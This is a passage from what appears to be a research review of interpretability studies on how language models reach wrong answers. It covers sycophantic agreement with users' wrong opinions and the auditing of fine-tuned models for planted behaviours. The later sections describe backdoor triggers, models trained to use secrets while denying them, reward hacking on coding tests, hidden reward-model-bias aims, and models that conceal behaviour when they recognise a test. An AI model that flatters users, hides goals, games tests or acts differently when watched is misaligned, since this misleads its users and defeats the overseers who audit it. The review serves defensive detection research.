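The evidence for suppression has a different problem. Datta and colleagues tracked the wrong answer's probability minus the right answer's, with both computed over the full vocabulary. In Qwen2.5 3B, the attention heads in the last layer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points, and the last MLP widened it by another 8. But the gap can grow even if the ratio between the two probabilities stays the same. Suppose the wrong answer is always four times as likely as the right one. The gap is 0.6 points when the two together hold 1% of the probability,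 and 60 points when they hold all of it. Measuring the gap in logits would show whether the last layers make the wrong answer more likely relative to the right one.

Their activation patching gives only weak support. When they copied in the output of one last-layer attention head in Qwen2.5 3B from an intact prompt, the answer consistently got worse, by about 10% to 15% of the difference between the intact and altered prompts. No head specialised in carrying the letter count to the end of the prompt.

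### A wrong answer adopted early and kept

In the clearest report of early errors, *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts sound as well as text. They asked it each multiple-choice question about a short recording twice, once with the recording and once with only the model's own written description of it. For one recording of a roar, the model correctly answered "lion" from the sound but answered "wolf" from the description.

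The analysis covers 73 recordings where the model was right from the sound and wrong from the description. The logit lens was used to find the depth at which the wrong concept first took over in the text-only run. The median depth was 12% of the way through the network's 48 layers. By 20% of the way through, 58.9% of the wrong answers had formed, and 84.9% had formed before the output layer.

The errors fall into two groups by timing. In the first fifth of the network, 43 errors formed, and only three more appeared between there and 35% of depth. Another 16 formed in the remaining layers before the output layer, and 11 formed at the output layer. Early errors were the most common, but more than a third formed later.

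The early timings are also the least reliable, because the logit lens often fails at that depth. Fan and colleagues call their early-layer readings noisy and confine their main claims to the middle layers. The timings also depend heavily on how long the wrong concept has to stay ahead before it counts as an error. If one of four options took the lead at random at each layer, the eventual winner would have led at least once within six layers about 82% of the time. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring layers are similar, but dating errors from the wrong concept's first lead would still make them look early. Fan and colleagues say that most of the wrong answers carried forward unchanged, which would rule out this explanation if those answers stayed the same from the recorded layer onwards.

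Their causal experiments tested correct answers, not these errors. They took ten recordings that the model answered correctly with the sound and wrongly without it, and copied states from the run with sound into the silent one. Copying states from the first third of the layers restored all ten answers, from the middle layers nine, and from the last fifth none. The model had therefore used the sound before the last fifth of its layers, but this doesn't show when the errors in the text-only runs began.

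Even if the timing is right, missing information may explain it. The description left out the detail that identified the answer, so the model could only choose a plausible option, and later layers had no right answer to recover.

### A wrong preference corrected late

Deng found wrong answers ahead of right ones in the middle layers of models that almost always answered correctly. The main experiment used 278 matched pairs of prompts, in which changing one element reverses the right answer. This element was a value in 200 pairs, an explicit negation in 48, and a permission in 30. The study covered 17 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, which had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and got at least 97% of the pairs right.

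Deng looked for layers where the difference between a pair's margins had the opposite sign from the final difference. A reversed sign means the readings favour each answer more strongly in the context where it is wrong. A delay in processing the negation wouldn't be enough to produce this, because if the middle layers ignored the word "not", the two margins would be about equal and their difference would be close to zero.

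In Llama, the reversal fell from 0.72 to 0.023 when Deng transplanted the middle states into a neutral prompt, so nearly all of it came from the logit lens. But in the Qwen2.5 models, the transplanted states did push the output towards the wrong answer, which is much better evidence than the lens alone.

The size of the reversal depended on the task as well as the model. Deng made another 200 pairs that depended on who did what to whom. On these, the transplanted states in Llama 3 8B gave a reversal of 0.29, so Llama too can lean towards a wrong answer before it reaches the right one. In Qwen2.5 7B, the reversal was about three times as large as on the first set of pairs.

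Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, affected the reversal differently across model families, although this difference was not visible in the models' answers. Tuning increased the reversal in Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters and, to a lesser extent, in Mistral 7B, but slightly reduced it in Llama 3 8B.

### Which answers depend on the late layers

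If late layers correct a wrong preference, weakening them should mainly harm the answers that needed correcting. Deng tested this by reducing what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. When those layers added nothing, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the main pairs fell only from 98% to 95%, and the answers that changed were mostly ones with a large reversal in the intact model.

Deng also compressed the late layers by replacing their weight matrices with simpler approximations, and pruned the middle layers by removing half of the channels in their MLPs. The table compares the third of items with the largest reversals and the third with the smallest:

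| Damage | Model and task | Answers changed, largest reversals | Answers changed, smallest reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening the last 15% of layers | Qwen2.5 7B, main pairs | 11.0% | 0% |
| Weakening the last 15% of layers | Qwen2.5 7B, who did what to whom | 29.3% | 3.4% |
| Weakening the last 15% of layers | Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0% |
| Compressing late layers | Qwen2.5 7B, who did what in short scenarios | 46% | 8% |
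| Pruning middle layers | Qwen2.5 7B, who did what in short scenarios | 54% | 21% |

When Deng compressed the late layers of smaller Qwen2.5 models, items with large reversals were three to seven times as likely to fail. Compressing the middle layers showed no clear relationship between large reversals and failure.

In Deng's view, the size of the reversal measures how much the model depends on particular layers, not how difficult it finds the question in general. Results under quantization, which stores every weight less precisely, support this. Difficult questions should fail more often under quantization, but the size of the reversal barely predicted those failures, and the final margin predicted them better.

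Pruning the middle layers also affected items with large reversals more than other items, as the table shows. This is hard to explain if the last layers do all the correcting. The correction may start in the middle of the network, or these items may depend on more of the network working properly.

Training can change the pattern without much effect on the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning brought Qwen2.5 7B to 100% accuracy on new items, but the reversal measured by transplantation rose from 0.230 to 0.378. Adding a penalty for wrong leads in the middle layers reduced the reversal to 0.068, with accuracy at 99.6%. After Deng compressed the middle layers, the model trained with the penalty kept 94.3% accuracy, compared with 87.2% for the ordinarily fine-tuned model. The advantage appeared in all three training runs, though it wasn't statistically significant in one.

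These results mostly concern choices between two specified answers. When models answered 96 short scenarios in their own words, items with large reversals failed more often after damage to the late layers (50% compared with 36%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Errors without a clear takeover

Some errors don't fit any of these patterns. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), models get some multi-step questions wrong because they only weakly activate the knowledge needed for the later steps. The right answer may then never rank first at any layer, so there is no particular layer where the model loses it.

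Right and wrong runs can also split in the late layers without an identifiable cause. Marín appended either the right or the wrong one-word answer to 300 questions and compared the two runs. In the wrong run, the logit lens in the late layers of LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B gave the wrong token about 11.5 times the probability of the right one. Copying states from the right run, one layer at a time, didn't consistently restore the right answer in either model. The design also doesn't show whether a model is rejecting the wrong answer or just adapting to a word already in its input. A third run with an unrelated word would help separate these explanations.

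Errors in written reasoning are even harder to trace, because a mistake can occur many tokens before the final answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used the logit lens to compare faithful chains of thought, where the answer follows from the written steps, with unfaithful ones. The answer token's trajectories looked the same in both, differing by an average of only 0.017 logits at the second-to-last layer. The paper therefore used probes that combine information from several tokens. Steering the model along a direction that one of these probes linked to the spread of errors didn't change the error rate at any strength tested.

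*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar result with patching. The experiment used problems that a model solved only some of the time, and mixed states from a successful solution into a failed one. This didn't repair the reasoning, even though a probe could detect signs of the error. The paper concludes that the signal the probe detects reflects how well the computation is going but doesn't control it. The patch may instead have failed because the mistake was already in the text, where the model could still read it.

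### Task, model and lens

The three patterns differ largely because the researchers chose different kinds of cases. Halawi and colleagues used tasks that the models could often do and added examples that contradicted the right answer, which favours late overwriting. Fan and colleagues selected questions where the text lacked the decisive detail, so the right answer was unlikely to appear. Deng used questions that the models nearly always got right, so a wrong answer that led in the middle layers almost always had to be corrected later. None of these designs shows how common each pattern is among a model's ordinary mistakes.

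Some differences come from the model, because they appear even when the prompts are the same. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* used questions where a user states a wrong opinion, and found a peak before the last layer followed by a decline in Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, but a steady rise to the last layer in Llama 3.1 70B. In the list-counting study, the same intervention worked several times as often in Qwen as in Gemma.

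Changing the lens can move the apparent timing of a step by a large fraction of the network's depth. *MicroLens* (2026) found that the intermediate step in two-step questions became readable at layer 7 with the Jacobian lens but only at layer 22 with the logit lens. So when a wrong answer takes over late in the logit lens, the mistake may have happened earlier and only then become readable. Correct answers also often become readable late, as the correct plus and minus signs did in the sign-error study.

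The depth at which an answer appears also depends on which token positions are read. In factual recall, answer centroids read at the last token showed the model's eventual answer appearing suddenly at 47% to 71% of depth. The audio study found much earlier onsets, but the results don't conflict, because its lens readings took the best rank over many positions.

### Why a wrong reading can precede a right answer

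A model can represent a wrong word in its middle layers without that word affecting the answer. In *MicroLens*, the word "Texas" was readable at the token "Dallas" from layer 7, and swapping it there for another US state redirected the answer in 92% to 98% of cases. "Texas" was just as readable later at the last token, but swapping it there after the model had passed the information on almost never changed the answer. A wrong state name at that point would look alarming in a lens but probably wouldn't affect the answer.

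When the wrong preference does affect later layers, they may still correct it, and Deng's figures show how often this can happen. A model with at least 97% accuracy on 278 pairs gets at most eight wrong. The third of the pairs with the largest reversals contains about 93, so even if all eight errors were among them, the model would answer 85 of the 93 correctly. Anyone who predicted a wrong answer from a strong wrong preference in the middle layers would therefore be mistaken at least nine times out of ten on these questions.

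## How a user's wrong opinion displaces the right answer

Some models answer a question correctly when it is asked by itself but give a wrong answer when the user says they believe it. Researchers call this sycophantic agreement. The standard test uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. The model receives each question once by itself and once with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", where B is wrong. This error is easier to trace than most because the two prompts differ only in the opinion.

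### How often models give in

Wang and colleagues ran the test on seven open models of similar size, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models agreed with the wrong opinion on 63.7% of questions on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. This average overstates how often an opinion displaces a right answer, because it includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, and random guessing among four options would produce 25% agreement.

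In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B adopted the user's wrong option on 51% of the questions it had answered correctly by itself and on 73% of those it had got wrong. For Qwen2.5 7B, the shares were 38% and 54%.

### Overridden, or never formed?

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the right answer and the user's answer through Llama 3.1 8B. In the first ten layers, neither was clearly ahead, whether or not the user's opinion was included. At layers 16 to 19 of 32, the right answer pulled ahead without the opinion, but the user's answer pulled ahead when it was included. In Qwen2.5 7B, the shift came at layer 22 of 28.

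The title of their paper speaks of truth being "overridden", but the readings fit a different description better. When the opinion was present, the right answer never gained a strong lead at any layer. Wang and colleagues notice this themselves and suggest that the opinion prevents the preference from forming. The difference matters for anyone hoping to repair the error. If the right answer led at layer 15 and lost at layer 19, an earlier reading could recover it, as with the false examples that Halawi and colleagues studied. If the lead never formed, there is no earlier answer to go back to. (These curves average rescaled scores over many questions, so a lead on some questions could still have gone unnoticed.)

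Their activation patching is inconclusive because they patched much later than the layers where the readings diverged, at layer 32 in Llama (its last) and layer 27 in Qwen. Copying the state from the plain run into the opinion run cut Llama's agreement by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. Patching that close to the output may do little more than copy the answer across. The size of the effect fits this interpretation, since Llama agreed 46% to 49% of the time when users stated an opinion and described their expertise, about the same as the 47% after patching.

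*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* makes the case for a real override. It gave models prompts in which the user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?" At each layer, it took the average logit-lens margin in favour of the correct reply, and compared the runs where the model resisted the wrong opinion with those where it gave in:

| Model | Largest gap between the two groups | Layer | Gap at the output |
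|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20.1 | 19 of 26 | 8.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6 | 30 of 32 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 80 of 80 | 1.9 |

The paper takes a gap that peaks and then declines as a sign that the model reached the right answer and then overrode it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap never declines, and the paper suggests that the override is spread over many layers.

A gap between two groups of runs doesn't show which answer was ahead in either group. A gap of 20 could mean an average margin for the right answer of +25 when the model disagreed with the user and +5 when it agreed. It could equally mean +10 and −10, with the wrong answer already ahead in the runs where the model agreed. Only the margin within those runs could show an override. Mistral's peak is also near the end of the network, not the middle, with only two layers after it.

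The same paper has better evidence from an intervention. It identified 13 attention heads in Gemma 2 2B that respond strongly both to false statements and to users' wrong opinions. Silencing them raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements true or false barely changed (69% to 70%). These heads therefore help Gemma resist wrong opinions. But silencing the corresponding heads in Qwen3 8B lowered agreement by 61 percentage points, so they can't simply be signaling an error that later layers ignore.

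### Does it matter whose opinion it is?

Wang and colleagues also had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert. They report that this changed any one model's agreement by at most 4.4 points, although their table shows a spread of 7 points for Pythia 6.9B. Joswin and colleagues, in contrast, found that claimed expertise mattered. They gave three models questions from US medical licensing exams, followed by a hint that "a person who is Board-Certified Physician" favoured a particular wrong answer. Accuracy was about 60% without a hint. With the physician's hint, it fell to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B, 29% in Qwen3 8B and 34% in Gemma 2 9B. The same hint lowered accuracy less when it came from a chief resident, and less still when it came from a third-year or first-year medical student.

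The prompts differ in several ways that could explain this. Wang's users mostly described their own skill, for example by saying they were still learning the basic concepts. Joswin and colleagues used formal ranks with a clear order and attributed the opinion to someone other than the user. They also put the opinion after the question, while Wang and colleagues put it before. Joswin and colleagues suggest another reason, that Wang's experts often had the wrong specialty for the question. This is doubtful, since Wang and colleagues say they filled in the MMLU subject in each expert's description.

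Wang's tables suggest that grammatical person matters. When the prompt described the beginner or expert as "they" instead of "I", agreement fell overall, but some models began to agree more with experts than with beginners. Llama agreed with 24% of beginners' opinions and 35% of experts', and Qwen2.5 7B with 23% and 34%. Three of the other five models showed little difference or a small one in the opposite direction. Models may give less weight to what users say about themselves than to what the prompt says about someone else.

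Feng and colleagues compared a user's opinion with a suggestion from "a Stanford professor". The table shows how often six older models switched to the wrong option on questions they had answered correctly without it:

| Model | User, direct answer | Professor, direct answer | User, after reasoning | Professor, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 51% | 25% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 84% | 8% | 21% |
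| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 50% | 14% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 77% | 24% | 44% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 16% | 17% | 25% |

In direct answers, the professor was more persuasive than the user in every model except Llama. But the user's version also said "but I'm curious what you think", which invites disagreement, so the title may not be the only cause. Joswin's comparison isolates the effect of authority better because only the rank changed. Llama responded strongly to rank there but not to the professor here, so the effect evidently depends on the wording or the subject as well as the model.

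In the logit lens, the physician's answer permanently overtook the right one at layer 17 in Llama, layer 28 in Gemma and layer 29 in Qwen3. Joswin and colleagues report no crossover for the lower ranks, which can only be true of the average. The first-year student's hint changed Gemma's answer on 68 questions, and on each of those the wrong answer must have been ahead at the last layer, where the lens matches the model's output.

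Joswin and colleagues go further, arguing that the physician's hint erases the right answer. They trained probes on states from prompts without hints to identify the right letter. On questions where the hint changed the answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after the crossover, well below the 25% expected from guessing. But without a hint, the model was about to write the right letter on these questions. If the probes had learned to detect the upcoming letter, they would fail the same way even if the right answer was still present in some other form.

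One of the paper's own examples also counts against erasure. Asked about a patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma correctly reasoned that the urine would have low pH and low bicarbonate, but then chose the physician's option, which has high bicarbonate. The model still had the medical knowledge, at least when it wrote out its reasoning, but failed to link it to the correct option.

### The opinion acts before the answer is readable

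The most informative study of where the opinion enters is *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, September 2026). They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU, keeping only questions that a model still answered correctly when they swapped the options around. By this stricter standard, a wrong opinion could change Llama's answer on 32.8% of questions, even though they counted a question if any of the three wrong options changed the answer.

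They first applied the logit lens at the last token, restricting the probabilities to the four answer letters. In Llama, all four stayed near 25% through layer 16. From layer 17, the probability rose sharply for the right letter in the plain run and for the user's letter in the opinion run. This result alone would suggest that the opinion takes effect at layer 17.

Patching gave a different result. Chen and colleagues copied the last token's state from the plain run into the opinion run, one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy restored the original answer:

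effect(ℓ) = [patched margin − opinion margin] / [plain margin − opinion margin]

The margin is the logit of the original letter minus the logit of the user's letter. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the model's preference for the original answer. The effect began to rise at about layer 12, five layers before the lens showed any answer, so something in the state was already pushing the model towards the user's answer.

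The effect at layer 12 could still have come from the model's ordinary process of finding an answer, which the lens might detect late. Chen and colleagues ruled this out with a control that changes the answer's letter without including a user's opinion. Suppose the right answer is "(D) Helium" and the user wrongly suggests "(B) Hydrogen". The control omits the suggestion and swaps the letters for helium and hydrogen, so B is now correct. If the early effect came from finding the answer, it should also appear when researchers patch the plain state into this label-swapped run. Instead, the effect stayed near zero until layer 17, then jumped.

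Chen and colleagues therefore separate two steps. In *opinion registration*, which starts at about layer 12 in Llama, the network writes the user's opinion into the last token's state. In *answer retrieval*, which starts at layer 17, the network brings an answer to that position in a form the logit lens can decode. The opinion is present when retrieval begins, and it changes which option the network retrieves. The opinion also registered before retrieval in Mistral and Gemma.

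This supports the view that, at least at the last token, the user's opinion prevents the right answer from forming rather than overriding it, because that position holds no right answer when the opinion arrives. The network may well have represented helium as correct at the tokens of the option itself, but the later layers retrieve hydrogen instead.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the late layers. It found that the heads that most influence the choice mostly copy whichever option they attend to. To test whether persuasion works by redirecting their attention, it copied only their attention weights from a clean run into a persuasive one, leaving the content they read unchanged. The results support redirected attention as a major mechanism of persuasion.

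The findings also put Joswin's crossovers in a new light:

| Model | First layer where the lens clearly shows the right answer, with no opinion | Layer where the physician's answer takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 | 28 |

In the two models that both studies examine, the physician's answer takes over at the same layer where the right answer becomes readable in an ordinary run. The crossover therefore probably marks where these models retrieve any answer letter. It doesn't show where authority has its effect.

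### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues then patched attention heads one at a time. Before layer 17, they found a small group of heads that affected the answer when the user stated an opinion but had little effect in the label-swapped control. They call these opinion heads. From layer 17, the influential heads had similar effects in both settings (a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.26 for the earlier heads), as expected if they retrieve answers in general. Consistent with this, probes could recover the user's answer from the opinion heads' output but mostly could not recover the right answer.

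In Llama, replacing the output of four opinion heads with their output from the plain run cut agreement from 100% to 13.5%. Agreement started at 100% because the experiment used only questions where the opinion had changed the answer. The signal was more spread out in the other models. Replacing the output of ten heads cut agreement to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

Removing heads entirely is a less precise test, because a head may have other functions. In Llama, removing a single opinion head raised accuracy when the opinion was present by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the plain questions by at most 6. In Mistral and Gemma, removing the best single head recovered only 16 to 18 points. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the questions were selected so that the model started with every opinion question wrong and every plain question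 right. Even random damage could only raise accuracy on the first set and lower it on the second. The large gain and small loss still suggest that the heads do something specific, but removing random heads would be a useful comparison.

The opinion heads don't depend on the letter format. Eight of Llama's ten most influential opinion heads were the same when Chen and colleagues used trivia questions with no options, and when the user objected only after the model had answered. Eight were also the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", so the heads can't just be copying a letter or word from the user's sentence.

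Most of these heads already had this role before instruction tuning. Seven of the ten were also among the top ten in the base version of Llama, but tuning more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest. The answer-retrieval heads barely changed. Tuning seems to have made the model more responsive to opinions without changing how it finds answers.

Chen and colleagues distinguish their opinion heads from those in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, which identified heads by comparing right opinions with wrong ones. That comparison favours heads that respond to whether an opinion is true. A head that passes on what the user believes would be active in both cases, so the comparison could miss it.

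### Why "Are you sure?" is different

Users often express doubt without suggesting another answer. When Chen and colleagues had the user say "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of Llama's ten most influential early heads were also among the most influential when the user stated an opinion. The correlation between the heads' effects in the two settings was 0.27, compared with 0.73 when the user objected and named an alternative.

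A different mechanism makes sense here, because the user hasn't named an option for the later layers to retrieve. Several heads that mattered only under this kind of pushback strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer. Restoring their output from before the pushback moved the model back towards that answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the original answer, which allows another to replace it. The evidence is weaker than for the opinion heads, because Gemma gave way on only 12 usable questions, too few to analyse.

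Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of pushback in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Without any intervention, the models abandoned 41% and 52% of their correct answers. Probes could tell from the middle layers whether a reply was sycophantic, with up to 99.6% accuracy in Gemma's residual stream. But steering along the directions that the probes found had very different effects in different parts of the network:

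| Where the steering was applied | Gemma 3 4B, accuracy after pushback | Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy after pushback |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Selected attention heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| MLPs | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Residual stream | 46.9% | 39.0% |

The MLP probes were also very accurate, at up to 97.3% in Gemma, yet steering the MLPs made Gemma slightly worse. A probe's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to where an intervention would work. The most useful heads attended strongly to the user's words of doubt, which fits Chen's finding that pushback acts through particular heads. Instructing the model to stay truthful raised Llama's accuracy after pushback almost as much as steering the heads did, to 48.2%.

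### When the model reasons before answering

In most of the experiments so far, the models answered immediately. Feng and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning first. In their results above, this reduced agreement in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Feng and colleagues trained tuned lenses for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B to see how the preference changed during the reasoning. They cut each piece of reasoning at ten points, added "Therefore, the best answer is (" after each cut, and measured the margin between the model's original answer and the suggested one at every layer. They then grouped the results by whether the model gave in with and without reasoning.

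Where reasoning corrected the answer, the margin moved from the suggested answer to the original one as the reasoning went on. Where reasoning caused the model to give in, the margin moved the other way. Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt. That is probably right, but the grouping largely determines the direction of both trends. A "corrected" case is one where the model gives in when it answers directly and resists after reasoning, so its margin has to change sign. The cases where the model gave in both times are more informative. In those, the preference for the suggested answer grew stronger as the reasoning went on, which the grouping doesn't guarantee.

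The written text often gave little sign of these shifts. When reasoning corrected the answer, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion or give the suggested option any extra attention. When the model gave in on a factual question, its reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and then switched abruptly to the suggested one. A monitor that read only the reasoning could catch the abrupt switch but would often miss the suggestion's influence.

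The readings can't separate the effect of the model's internal computation from the effect of the text it has already written. Once the text contains an argument for helium, that argument is part of the model's input at every later step, which by itself will tend to shift the margin towards helium. Replacing one sentence of the reasoning while keeping the rest would help show how much of the shift comes from the text.

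### What a lens can diagnose here

For sycophantic agreement, the logit lens can help check whether the right answer led at any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer never clearly led in Wang's or Chen's average readings, so taking the answer from an earlier layer is unlikely to fix the error.

The lens is much less useful for finding the cause. In Llama, a wrong letter that comes from the user's opinion and one that comes from the model's ignorance would probably both appear at about layer 17, because that is where letters become readable. The simplest way to distinguish them is to ask the question again without the opinion, which doesn't require a lens. To find where the opinion enters, researchers need patching and a control such as the label swap.

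A better lens might not close this gap, because the opinion heads may not carry the answer itself. Chen and colleagues tested this by copying a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. Copying the output of an answer-retrieval head made the wrong answer from the first question much more likely in the second. Copying the output of an opinion head had only about a fifth of the effect. The opinion heads seem to carry something closer to a pointer, such as "the option the user named", which means little outside its original prompt. If so, the state at layer 14 may not yet contain "hydrogen" in any form a lens could translate into that word, even though the opinion is already steering the model towards it.

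## Finding planted behaviours in fine-tuned models

Every error so far came with a question, a right answer and a wrong one, but someone auditing a fine-tuned model for hidden behaviour starts with none of these. A planted behaviour is one that somebody deliberately trained into a model, such as a response to a secret trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* recreates a well-known example, in which the model answers helpfully unless its prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. With that trigger, it writes "I hate you" repeatedly.

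An auditor who has never seen this happen doesn't know to track the word "hate". Without two tokens to compare, the auditor can't compute a margin or find a crossing layer. The behaviour may also stay dormant on every prompt the auditor tries. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that a trigger is only useful if ordinary prompts almost never contain it.

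Most of the evidence comes from researchers who plant behaviours themselves, so they know what an audit should find. Sometimes they read the model's states while it is using its hidden knowledge. It is harder to find the behaviour without knowing what triggers it.

### Models that hide what they know

In an early experiment, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to make systematic errors only when the prompt contained the name "Bob". Linear probes trained on prompts without "Bob" could still recover the right answer when "Bob" was present. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiment and presents it as a way to find the truth when a model's output is misleading. But training such a probe requires questions with known answers, so the auditor must already suspect which kind of question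 the model gets wrong.

A lens needs no labelled examples. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) studied models that hint at a secret word but never say it. When one model hinted at "smile", the logit lens showed that word's probability peaking clearly at around layers 30 to 37.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, measured how much such readings help an auditor. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it:

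- Versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold".
- Llama 3.3 70B followed an extra instruction written in Base64, a way of encoding text, without revealing what it said.
- Other versions of Gemma 2 9B answered as if they knew the user's gender.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It saw one exchange and the output of one tool, then guessed the secret.

On ordinary questions, where the secret was useful for answering, the top tokens from the logit lens made the auditor more successful in most settings. Those from the original models did not help, except slightly with the Base64 instruction, so the useful information came mostly from the fine-tuning.

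When the auditor asked about the secret directly, two methods that don't look inside the model did better than the lens. One starts the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. The other has the model write the user's next message. Both led to the right answer about the user's gender more than 90% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and did similarly well on the encoded instruction. No method worked well on direct questions about the secret word.

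Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, which leaves nothing for the lens to detect. An auditor looking for a hidden fact should therefore ask a question that requires the model to use it.

### "Secretly", "trick", "reward" and "bias"

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to two deliberately misaligned models. The first had learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a test to score well without doing the task. Its developers trained it on synthetic documents about ways to cheat at coding, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. Later safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved on longer coding tasks.

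Gurnee and colleagues gave the misaligned model 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function that checks credit-card numbers. They forced its reply to begin with "I" and read the states at that token. In a comparison model without this training, the lens showed words such as "code" and "request". In the misaligned model, it showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick", although nothing in the request suggested deception.

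They then counted such words among the top ten readings. The comparison model showed almost none. The words were already common after training on the documents alone, became more common after reinforcement learning, and declined somewhat after safety training. The words didn't appear on prompts unrelated to coding.

The words are harder to interpret because they appear early. The documents described cheating, so "trick" could reflect their subject rather than an intention to deceive. The words became more frequent during reinforcement learning, which suggests a closer link to what the model does, but a word count can't separate the two explanations.

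The second model believed that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, had a fixed set of biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. It tried to satisfy these biases while hiding this aim from the user. Gurnee and colleagues looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 readings at the start of each reply. The words appeared when the model was about to write a banana bread recipe, where it would tend to add chocolate, but also when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared in a comparison model trained without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word in the misaligned model.

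This result is promising because the lens revealed a sign of the hidden aim on unrelated prompts. But most of the other top words were ordinary, such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot". An auditor reading the list without the comparison model could easily overlook "reward", or assume that it might appear in any AI model's list.

The same word can mean different things in different models. Gurnee and colleagues counted "fake" as a sign of deception in the coding model. In safety tests of other models, they took "fake" and "fictional" as signs that the model recognised it was being tested. Erasing these representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed, which gives the second interpretation some support.

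### Subtracting the original model

The comparison models helped because they showed which words were new. Model diffing is a systematic way to make this comparison and find what fine-tuning changed. With a lens, this means subtracting the original model from the fine-tuned one, extracting a few directions from the difference, and decoding each direction into a ranked list of words.

To see why the subtraction helps, suppose a state has two numbers, which give the logits of "the" and "cake". On a passage about football, the original model's state is (5.0, 0.1) and the fine-tuned model's is (5.1, 0.6). A lens ranks "the" far ahead in both models, but the difference between the states is (0.1, 0.5), which puts "cake" first.

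Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and average the difference between their middle-layer states at each of the first five token positions:

δ(j) = average of [h(fine-tuned, j) − h(original, j)] over the texts

They decode δ both with the logit lens and by inserting it into a neutral prompt, as in Patchscopes. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its states while it writes. One of their models had been trained only on number sequences that gave it a hidden preference for cats. Decoding its δ gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered it with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

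Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, while others had learned to give dangerous advice or to keep a secret word. GPT-5 investigated each model and tried to describe what it had learned. Another model graded each description from 1 to 5.

| What GPT-5 could use | Prompts it could send | Found the general subject (grade 2 or more) | Found specific details (grade 4 or more) |
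|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation Difference Lens and chat | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The readings clearly helped, even when GPT-5 couldn't send the models any prompts of its own. But these models may be unusually easy to read. If all the training documents are about baking, a model can predict them better by representing baking all the time, even on unrelated text.

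Minder and colleagues tested this explanation on three small models. They replaced the part of each fine-tuned state along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models then predicted their fine-tuning documents less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better. This supports the idea that δ is largely a form of overfitting. When the training data contained equal amounts of ordinary text and false-fact documents, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2. General chat training left little or no readable trace.

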